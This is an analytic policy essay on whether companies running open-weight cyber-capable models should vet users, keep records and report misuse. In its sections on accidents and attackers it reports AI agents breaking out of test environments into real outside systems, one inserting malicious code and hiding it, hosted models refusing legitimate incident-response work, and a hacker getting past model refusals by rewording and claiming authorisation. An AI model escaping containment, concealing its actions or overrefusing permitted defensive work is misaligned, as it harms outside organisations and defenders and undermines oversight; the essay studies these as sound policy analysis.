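Even Z.ai, which publishes its models' weights, restricted GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations. Z.ai then released the model under the permissive MIT licence, so it evidently did not think someone must always know who the users are.

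One objection to premise 1 is that vetting is largely voluntary. Providers may check users because it is prudent or good for business, without believing that they owe it to anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that frontier developers have enormous training costs to fund, and suspect that some announcements about dangerous cyber abilities amount to "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". Restricting a model to selected customers can also make it seem more valuable. Mark Dowd, a well-known security researcher quoted by Begeek, objects to large private companies deciding alone what is acceptable in security work.

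Whatever the providers' motives, the capabilities are real. Government testers in Britain and the United States, who have no model to sell, have measured them. But those motives are a reason to examine each of the providers' conditions separately before copying it. OpenAI's indemnity clause, for example, doesn't help identify users. Premise 1 is plausible if it means only that somebody should know who has access to the most dangerous capabilities and why.

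### Marginal risk once a model is public

A more serious objection to premise 2 is that a company that downloads a published model may add no risk, because anyone else can download it too. This objection relies on marginal risk, the risk an act adds beyond what would exist without it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked the idea out for open-weight models. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. Their method has six steps:

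1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected input until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testing. Defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, to which they had better access, and could pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open-weight models. They judged the marginal risk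 low at the time, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

That finding is now dated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the group had spent about $100,000. The researchers were imitating an unsophisticated hacker, so the experiment shows what such a hacker could do, but not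 how many are doing it.

Opinions differ on how much harm will follow. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the capabilities available to malicious actors, but add that defenders benefit too. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that the result looks more like an acceleration of existing problems than a new kind of risk. He largely kept this view after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, but admitted he was nervous about it.

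All of this concerns the marginal risk of publishing a model. The marginal risk of one more company using that model could be close to zero even if publishing it was a disaster. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attacker has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into a particular network unaided and a 20 per cent chance with a restricted frontier model. A provider that admits this attacker adds 18 percentage points. Now suppose that a public model gives the attacker a 15 per cent chance. An enterprise that lets the attacker use an unaltered copy of it adds nothing, because the attacker could already download the same model.

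On the same figures, however, the provider now adds only 5 points. The marginal-risk objection therefore also weakens the case for vetting at frontier providers whenever a public model can do nearly as much. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores about as well on Epoch AI's cyber index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Anyone who relies on the objection should accept that providers could stop vetting users for abilities that old. Saxe (2026) takes roughly this position in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that attackers already have capable open-weight models and are unlikely to rely on closed models, where providers can watch what they do. He concludes that providers should make frontier cyber capabilities widely available, while monitoring use and responding rapidly to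 abuse. This would also treat the two groups equally, by relaxing the providers' checks.

The objection is weaker when a company supplies more than the published file. Each attack on Firefox cost Epoch AI about $1,000, but its total research spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A company that sells a finished system saves its customers much of that expense and effort. If it has also trained the model on years of penetration-test reports, its customers get a model they could not download anywhere. But Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any provider when they used GLM-5.3, so the right comparison for a company's product may be a hosted service that anyone can rent.

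Evaluators could measure what a company's changes add to the public model, but few make this kind of comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools and closed models. Even a good measurement wouldn't settle the policy, because Kapoor and colleagues' method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Premise 2 needs amending in any case, because the risk of granting access depends on the capability, the user, and what that user could get elsewhere.

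### What an employer knows that a provider does not

Premise 3 is broadly right about the technical controls, which pass to the enterprise when it runs the model itself. But the enterprise can't notice the same suspicious pattern in many customers' accounts, as a large provider can.

The two also have different relationships with their users. A frontier provider serves strangers, so it asks for identity documents and a description of their work. A bank already knows its security engineers and assigns their work, so it would learn almost nothing by verifying their identities again.

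A company that vets its own engineers knows who its users are, but nobody outside the company has reviewed what it wants to do with the model. OpenAI provides that review when it vets a bank. The lack of outside review matters little for a supervised bank with a genuine security team. It matters a great deal for a small firm whose owner is planning an attack, because vetting the staff, however thoroughly, would not make the firm less dangerous.

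The employer's advantage disappears when a company sells access to outsiders. Suppose a security firm first runs a downloaded model on its own network. Its users are employees, and the objection applies fully. It then sells written reports to clients, but its staff still give the model every instruction. Finally, it opens a website where anyone with a payment card can tell the model what to attack. The firm now serves strangers, as a provider does, and has the same practical means of identifying them and cutting them off. It knows no more about these customers than it would if it had trained the model itself. Its only remaining substantial defence is that they could have obtained the same abilities elsewhere.

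### Duty following control

Dries Buytaert (2026), founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, gives the fullest defence of premise 4 in *Responsibility follows control*. Buytaert would hold each party involved with an open-weight model responsible for its own decisions. Model creators would answer for testing and release, distributors for provenance and file integrity, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

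He compares this with road safety in the United States. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government standards, and drivers pass a test before they get a licence. Bars need licences too, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

Buytaert's argument clearly supports a duty to control staff and software agents. He centres AI governance on permissions, isolation, audit logs, rate limits, human approval and the ability to undo an action, because these controls apply where someone can still prevent harm. Audit logs would also help companies meet a duty to keep records, though he does not propose that companies report misuse to a public body.

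His proposal offers much less support for identity checks. He lists access restrictions among the things a repository such as Hugging Face controls, but the duties he gives distributors concern the file, not the person downloading it. One could argue from his principle that distributors able to restrict access should sometimes do so, but he doesn't draw that conclusion.

On vetting onward users, he holds the user responsible for deliberate misuse. His example of the bar supports requiring a seller to refuse a customer who shows obvious signs of danger, but not to investigate every customer's background. Drivers need a licence whoever made the car, but the state issues it, so that comparison fits a public body vetting enterprises better than an enterprise vetting its customers.

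Control can also settle who should carry a duty without showing that the duty should exist. Anley compares AI that writes exploits to a hammer, which is indispensable for building but can also be a weapon. A hardware shop controls who it sells hammers to, yet nobody expects it to ask for identification. Premise 4 can therefore help decide who carries a duty only if the size of the risk already justifies one, and the marginal-risk objection casts doubt on that justification for an unaltered public model.

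People who accept premise 4 may still disagree about timing. Williams and colleagues, cited by Ansari, hold that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers should come before direct regulation of companies that fine-tune or build on somebody else's model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developer of an open-weight model and its user. They advised developers to state which safety practices they were leaving to others, and companies choosing a model to check which practices were already in place and supply or negotiate for the rest. A legislator could reasonably want the division of responsibility to be clearer before penalising a company for failing to do its part.

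### Movement from vetted to unvetted models

Supporters of extension can also argue that uneven rules could reduce the oversight they are meant to provide. If checks make restricted models tiresome to use, people will switch to downloaded models that no provider monitors.

Some security teams have switched to self-hosted open-weight models after hosted models refused their requests. In July 2026, an OpenAI system under test broke into Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse 17,600 intrusion logs with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but the models largely refused, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The engineers then moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own machines. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience at another company, where Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused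 to check the company's own software. TechTarget also reports that security vendors are adding self-hosted models so they can reroute tasks that hosted models decline.

The users in these cases were escaping refusals, which vetting can remedy. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme within days of the company's switch. Earlier admission might have made the switch unnecessary, at least for the work that OpenAI's models could do.

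Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, gives more direct evidence. He complains in Begeek that even the relaxed programmes give inconsistent answers and change their limits almost daily, which he says pushes serious researchers towards models such as GLM. This is one practitioner's account, and others run models locally for different reasons. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of CrowdFense, finds the vetted programmes infantilising, but he prefers local models for finding and exploiting flaws because he fears that a cloud service could leak sensitive discoveries. He would presumably still prefer them if the programmes became pleasant to use. TechTarget also cites tests in which no single model found more than 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities, so vendors have reason to use several models even without refusals.

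*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) points out that most organisations can't switch to open-weight models as easily as Hugging Face, whose business is hosting them, and that even Hugging Face lost time. It also says that state-sponsored attackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them. The available evidence shows that some defenders, and apparently some attackers, do switch, but not how much of this switching results from vetting.

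It also gives little reason to expect that equal checks would stop companies from moving from hosted services to downloaded models. A company that left a hosted service because of refusals could register its downloaded model, pass an identity check and still have a model that refuses less. A company worried about confidentiality would still keep its data on its own systems. The checks would have the benefit of bringing some of these users back under a form of oversight, but only if they complied. Thompson himself wants more open access with penalties for abuse, and thinks further tightening would be a mistake. Providers could reduce the movement more directly by approving defenders before an emergency and making approved access more predictable.

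### Accidents at legitimate firms

Companies can also cause harm unintentionally when a capable model does something unexpected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and carried on.

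MacCarthy lists further cases. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide what it had done. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems after the testing firm Irregular made a configuration error. He also includes Kimi K3's escape from its test environment, which did not involve breaking into anyone else's systems.

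The marginal-risk objection is much weaker when the harm is accidental. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse, where it matters that the attacker could have used another copy. If a bank's agent gets out of a test environment and damages a supplier's network, that damage would not have happened if the bank had not run the agent, however many other people had the same weights. Knowing all its employees would not have helped the bank prevent the damage, since none of them meant any harm.

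Identity checks would not have prevented these incidents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would pass any check on who they are and what work they do. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed that the test environment was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Woodward and Rogoyski think the models were doing what OpenAI had told them to, within limits that OpenAI had failed to enforce.

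As they point out, any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. An enterprise would isolate tests from the internet, give each agent narrow permissions, and keep someone available to stop it. In its release notes for Kimi K3, Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits where an agent must stay within defined boundaries. The danger of accidents is a good reason to require such measures of companies that run capable models, including those with no outside users. It is an equally good reason to require them of frontier providers, because the models that reached other organisations' systems in these incidents were all closed.

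## Whether vetting enterprises would reach attackers

Checks on enterprises can prevent deliberate attacks only if attackers reach a model through an enterprise or have to pose as one. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a reason to doubt that they do. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Amodei objected that it would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

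He still called open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones and supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He also acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies, including Anthropic, from competition, so on this point he was arguing against Anthropic's commercial interest.

### From a ban to a user check

Amodei's objection applies almost unchanged to a rule that makes enterprises identify themselves before they download a model. A bank that registers was already very unlikely to attack anyone, and a criminal gang can copy the files from someone who doesn't check identities. Registration might expose a gang that poses as a business, but a gang has no reason to do that if it can get an identical copy without registering.

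The objection is weaker when the enterprise has to vet other people. A law-abiding company can have a criminal customer, a dishonest employee or an intruder on its network. If it sells a scanning service that customers direct themselves, a criminal may find that service easier to use than running a large model. Amodei's claim is about the businesses, so it doesn't rule out misuse by people who use their products or accidents at honest companies.

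### Whether rules still raise the cost for lawbreakers

Mark MacCarthy's Tech Policy Press article answers a similar objection from AI reporter Tony Peng, who thinks a US ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy likens this to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, and he thinks the public is much safer for it. They also prohibit copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, even though some people break these laws. He thinks a ban would push a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies.

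MacCarthy defends a ban on models that fail a safety review. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than vetting because every copy of a banned model would be illegal, and a website or cloud company could remove any it found. Under a vetting rule, many copies would be lawful, so the company would first have to find out who was running each one.

MacCarthy's comparison with guns doesn't fit files very well. Someone has to manufacture each gun, and the police can take it away. Copying a model takes little more than bandwidth and disk space, and seizing one copy has no effect on the others. Copyright infringement is a closer comparison, since pirated films are also files, but it is discouraging for MacCarthy. Decades of enforcement have made piracy less convenient without making popular films hard to find. A model released under a permissive licence should be even easier to find, because sharing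 it doesn't infringe copyright.

The cost of running a large model is harder to avoid. An attacker without expensive hardware would have to rent machines to run a model the size of Kimi K3, and the rental company could run its own checks. Smaller models, though, run on an ordinary computer.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Yet the same newsletter contains evidence that enforcement can make criminals' work slower and harder without putting them out of business. Operation Endgame, an international police effort, has repeatedly shut down services that spread malware for other criminals. One service that disappeared in May 2024 was back by October, and another returned within three months. In the meantime, customers had to rebuild their methods, and criminals tightened their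 rules on who could buy malware from certain brokers.

This supports MacCarthy's general point that a rule can be useful even if people evade it. But the police in these cases could seize servers and web domains that the criminals needed every day. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine doesn't depend on anything comparable.

### What attackers have used

Most of the well-documented attacks involved closed models. In the best known, a 2025 espionage campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company eventually detected the activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Claude also invented some results, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

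A much less skilled hacker, working alone, broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren takes the case from a June 2026 report by OALABS Research, whose analysts received a copy of the hacker's working files. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and he had edited his own CV on a server he used for attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted that the work was authorised. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that the logs contain no evidence that he made money.

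This case is a fairly good argument for vetting at a hosted provider, because the hacker would have found it much harder to prove he was authorised than to satisfy a model's objections. It is a weaker argument for vetting enterprises. Uren thinks the same hacker could now get similar help by running Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. Uren's judgement isn't based on a test, but a hacker who ran the model himself would have no provider or enterprise to persuade.

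Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports on a larger collection of cases from Cisco's Talos research group, in which hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and political activists.

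Only one case of misuse in that last collection involved Fable or Mythos models. It was illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. This is weak evidence that restricting access works, since the company is reporting on its own defences.

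The evidence supports a duty that starts at the level of Mythos Preview less strongly. The attackers used ordinary Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly observe that AI-aided campaigns have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A list that covered only the most dangerous open-weight models would omit many that are capable enough for such attacks.

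Fewer attacks using open-weight models have been documented. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, later known as LameHug, that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face, so a host could have seen and refused them even though the weights were public.

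*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 attributed to one Chinese-speaking individual. The hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program, which searched for weaknesses in internet-facing systems in Asia and tried to exploit them. Three autonomous attempts failed. The hacker got further by hand and took some data, but did not fully compromise any intended target. It is unclear whether the model ran on the hacker's own machines or on a hosted service. If the hacker was running a private copy, a duty on enterprises would have missed them.

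Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a broader claim by TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. TeamT5 says DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China, but it could not always identify the model used in an attack. The timing doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

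Attackers who want stronger models can now download them. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as the restricted Mythos 5 on the UK AI Security Institute's new cyber ranges. Criminals' past preference for closed models may therefore be a poor guide to what they will use next year.

### Detection bias

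Providers look for misuse of their own models and publish what they find, so we can't conclude from these cases that attackers mostly avoid open-weight models. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the 2025 campaign that it can see only how people use Claude. Nobody can monitor models that people run privately in the same way.

Talos' collection of logs has the same weakness. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that tools for cloud-based models leave logs of the user's instructions on the user's machine, and that hackers had exposed these logs by mistake. The sample therefore over-represents closed models and careless hackers. Even so, after an ordinary model refused to help one hacker, Talos saw the hacker switch to an uncensored model, which has few or no built-in refusals.

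A victim's security team is rarely in a better position, because it can see that someone is attacking very quickly but not necessarily which model the attacker is using.

Suppose, as an invented example, that investigators know of 45 attacks that used closed models and 5 that used open-weight ones. If they discover half of all attacks with closed models but only one in twenty with open-weight models, the true totals are 90 and 100. Open-weight models would then account for slightly more than half of these attacks, even though closed models outnumber them nine to one in the record. We can be fairly confident that the record understates the share of attacks that use open-weight models, but we don't know by how much, so we cannot tell from it how many attackers a duty on enterprises would affect.

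### Front companies, insiders and stolen access

Some attackers would deal with a vetted enterprise or apply to become one. An identity check confirms that a company exists and who runs it, so a harmful company can pass. Anthropic's 2026 account of misuse includes commercial spyware vendors and traces about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites were political manipulation rather than hacking, but the agency was a real business that could have completed a registration form.

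Criminals can also pay a legitimate company to apply for them. Leaked chats from the ransomware group Conti include a plan to have such a company secretly buy a licence for a security tool for the group. Anthropic's conditions for Red Team Access would make this slower and more expensive, because applicants must provide evidence of real testing work. A form requiring only a company's name and purpose would cause little delay.

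Insiders are a different problem, since they pass every check honestly. In December 2025, two Americans pleaded guilty to taking part in a conspiracy that used BlackCat ransomware against US companies. One had managed incident response at a security firm, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both jobs would count in an applicant's favor in a user check. US prosecutors have also described North Korean IT workers who used other people's identities to get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. Confirming that such people are on the payroll would not expose them, but an employer might catch them by monitoring what they do with a model.

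Stolen access is the best-documented link between attackers and law-abiding enterprises. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen API keys from its customers' systems and used them for further attacks. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The thief gets computing power at the victim's expense, and the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

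Careful vetting would not have prevented these thefts, because the customers were genuine. Some of the security conditions that accompany vetting might have limited the damage. For example, replacing API keys weekly, as Anthropic does for Red Team Access, would have shortened the three-week theft unless the thief could also get the new keys. Anthropic also describes criminals who got around identity checks by leading victims through a genuine check on a lookalike site and then taking over the verified session.

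Self-hosted models create a similar opening when an enterprise leaves its server exposed. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, does not require a password by default. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched someone use an exposed Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the tool requested at least seven models by name, four of them open-weight. Sysdig saw the tool aimed only at private practice systems, so its purpose is unclear, but using someone else's server without permission is still theft.

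Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three more operators who used exposed servers for offensive tools between March and May 2026. The servers were decoys that the researchers had set up to attract them. Many real servers are open to the same abuse. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint scan with the internet-mapping company Censys found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. About half could run code or interact with other systems. These hosts can belong to anyone who uses Ollama, and most may have nothing to do with advanced hacking models.

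Clark points out that the owner of an exposed server usually isn't watching it and would notice only an open connection and heavier use of the machine. Requiring enterprises to control access would help, because they would have to add a login and some monitoring. If they were instead required to identify themselves before download, the authorities would learn only who owned the unlocked server.

### An illustrative calculation

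If people made 100 attempts to misuse a listed open-weight model, the effect of requiring enterprises to vet users would depend on how many attempts went through an identifiable, law-abiding enterprise, what share of those its checks stopped, and what share of the people stopped gave up instead of finding another copy. Nobody has measured any of these, and every input below is invented.

| Scenario | Attempts through an enterprise | Share its checks stop | Share of those stopped who give up | Misuses prevented |
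|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| Few attackers use enterprises | 2 | 50% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Many attackers use enterprises | 40 | 50% | 40% | 8 |
| Weak checks | 10 | 20% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Strong checks | 10 | 90% | 40% | 3.6 |
| Most people find another copy | 10 | 50% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Most people give up | 10 | 50% | 80% | 4 |

At the starting point, ten of 100 attempts at misuse go through an enterprise. Enterprise checks stop five of those ten, and two of the five people stopped give up, so the other 98 misuses go ahead.

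The number of attempts that go through enterprises has the largest effect, moving the result from 0.4 to 8. This is partly because I gave it the widest range, which seems right given how little evidence the record contains about it. It also limits how many misuses checks can prevent. If only two attackers in a hundred use an enterprise, perfect checks would prevent at most two misuses, even if no blocked attacker looked for another copy of the model.

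The answer also depends on what "through an enterprise" means. If it covers only customers and employees, the low figure may be realistic, because the public record offers few examples involving open-weight models. The figure could be much higher if the phrase also covers intruders who use a company's server or credentials. But stopping intruders requires passwords, monitoring and quickly replacing stolen keys, which have little to do with vetting.

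Counting misuses also gives a teenager's misuse the same weight as an intelligence service's. The intelligence service can probably afford to run its own copy of the model, so vetting would tend to prevent the less serious misuses. But the hacker who broke into 14 companies was not especially skilled, so deterring amateurs could still prevent a good deal of harm.

### Evidence from other vetting regimes

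Cobalt Strike, like an open-weight model, is dual-use software that people can copy. Security teams use it to imitate intruders during authorised tests. Its owner, Fortra, screens buyers before selling them a licence, but criminals have used pirated copies for years, including in ransomware attacks on hospitals.

In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group obtained a US court order that let them disrupt the infrastructure behind unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. The following year, an international police operation led to the shutdown of 593 internet addresses linked to such copies. Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 per cent over two years.

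Vetting alone did not keep the tool away from criminals, since piracy was widespread while Fortra was already screening buyers. The 80 per cent fall came after legal and technical action against copies in use. The figure is Fortra's own, and some criminals moved to rival tools, so attacks may have fallen by much less. Vetting probably still helped indirectly, because a company that knows its lawful customers can more easily show that another copy is unauthorised.

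Open-weight models lack most of what made that enforcement possible. Cobalt Strike communicates with control servers that investigators can find by scanning the internet, while a model can run on a machine with no outside connection. Fortra could also sue over unauthorised copies of its software, but a developer that lets anyone copy its model has no such grounds, so a government would first have to make unregistered possession unlawful.

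The European Union's 2019 rules on explosives precursors control a physical product, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs. Members of the public generally cannot buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations, although countries may license some purchases. Professional buyers can, but the seller must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's line of business and the intended use, and keep the details for 18 months. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The seller's duties resemble the duties to identify an enterprise, keep records and report.

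The EU's scheme treats a business purpose as a reason to allow access but not as proof of honesty. The man who bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011 had bought fertiliser through a farming business that he had registered. Chemicals run out, so a buyer who wants more must return to a seller, who may notice an odd quantity or a change in the pattern of purchases. A download check would lack this advantage, because a company can keep using a model after downloading it once.

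It is hard to tell how many attacks these rules have prevented. According to the preamble to the 2019 regulation, the previous version, from 2013, helped reduce the threat, but the EU needed stronger controls. Simply comparing the number of attacks before and after the rules wouldn't prove much, because bombings are rare and many other things affect them.

Studies of know-your-customer checks in finance mostly suggest that they do little to prevent crime. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers seeking anonymous companies and wrote to about 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, although international standards required it. The firms were not banks, but banks rely on them to create companies that can be traced. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that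 anti-money-laundering policy as a whole affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. He based this on the money that authorities recover, so the estimate leaves out crimes that the checks deterred. The reports that banks file seem more useful for investigating crime. The US tax agency's criminal division says that in more than four-fifths of the cases it recently recommended for prosecution, the main suspect had a related report on file. The division might have found some of those suspects anyway, and a similar system for AI would produce reports only about people who used a model through an enterprise that monitored its users.

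## What the duties would cost defenders and ordinary firms

A duty that prevents only a few misuses could still be worth having if it burdened honest users very little. The burden would fall partly on security teams, which may need a capable model quickly, and partly on companies that run open-weight models for work unrelated to hacking.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of defenders relying on a self-hosted model is Hugging Face's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. They collected login credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Most of the more than 17,000 actions in the log had failed, so the investigators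 had to find the few that mattered.

Hugging Face gave the whole log to AI agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The agents ran on GLM-5.2 because safeguards on hosted models had blocked much of the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

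Hugging Face described keeping the stolen credentials in-house as a second benefit. It also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

A duty would have applied only under a low threshold, because GLM-5.2 would not meet a high one. If the model had been listed, a company that had already registered under an identification duty would have lost no time, but one that applied during the attack would have had to wait for approval. A review as long as Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access would have outlasted the intrusion. The law could allow provisional access in an emergency and review it afterwards, although an attacker could also claim an emergency.

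Controlling staff and agents would have been a smaller burden. Hugging Face knew who its responders were, so it could have given them and their agents permission by name. It would have had no onward users to vet as long as its own employees ran the model. But it also brought in outside forensic specialists, and it would have had to vet any who instructed the model themselves.

Under a record-keeping duty, Hugging Face would have had to store requests full of attack code and stolen credentials. That would be tolerable if the records stayed on its own machines and it replaced the credentials, as it did. If it had to send the records to a regulator, it would lose much of the confidentiality that makes self-hosting attractive. It would have had no misuse of GLM-5.2 to report, and it had already told the police about the intrusion.

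### Blocked work and confidential data

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, argues that no frontier provider offers legitimate incident responders a verified way around the safeguards. She recommends a vetted, self-hosted model as a backup. Her claim is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes for verified defenders by then. However, Hugging Face was let into OpenAI's programme only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

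The programmes had gaps. The security vendor PromptArmor points out that Anthropic's did not cover Fable 5, one of the models Hugging Face had tried. Security teams also reported blocks on models whose safeguards Anthropic had supposedly relaxed. Nobody has published how often safeguards block legitimate users, but OpenAI's own test of difficult requests suggests that it is common for advanced work.

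Better vetting by providers would not help every defender. Customers could not use Fable 5 under zero data retention, and Anthropic made access conditional on logging and human review. PromptArmor considers that condition unacceptable for many organisations, however well the safeguards work, because incident records can contain passwords and customers' personal information. A hospital investigating a break-in might have no right to send patient records to an AI company.

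These complaints are a strong argument against taking open-weight models away from defenders, but a weaker one against user checks, because a company that registered could keep using its model. The main danger for defenders is delay. A large bank would probably register in advance, but a small company might discover during its first serious attack that it had to register.

### Which companies would be covered

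On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It keeps its most sensitive work with an American provider and sends routine analysis to the cheaper Chinese models (Fortune, 2026). Anysphere has acknowledged building a Cursor product on a Moonshot model (Connecticut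 Public, 2026).

Little of this work involves hacking, and it is unclear whether any of the models would be on a list of advanced ones. If the model behind Airbnb's assistant were listed, Airbnb would have to vet guests who only wanted to change a booking. Guests type their own messages, so on a literal reading of Moonshot's test they control the model's inputs. A sensible rule would apply only to users who can get the model to do security work.

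Switching to an unlisted model to avoid the duties can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. If new models are added to the list every month, some companies will face duties for a model they have just built into a product.

Nobody knows how many companies run open-weight models. The committees found that Chinese ones are widely used but hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use, so that use doesn't appear in spending figures. A company can also rename a model and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Download counts don't help much either, because one company may download the same file hundreds of times.

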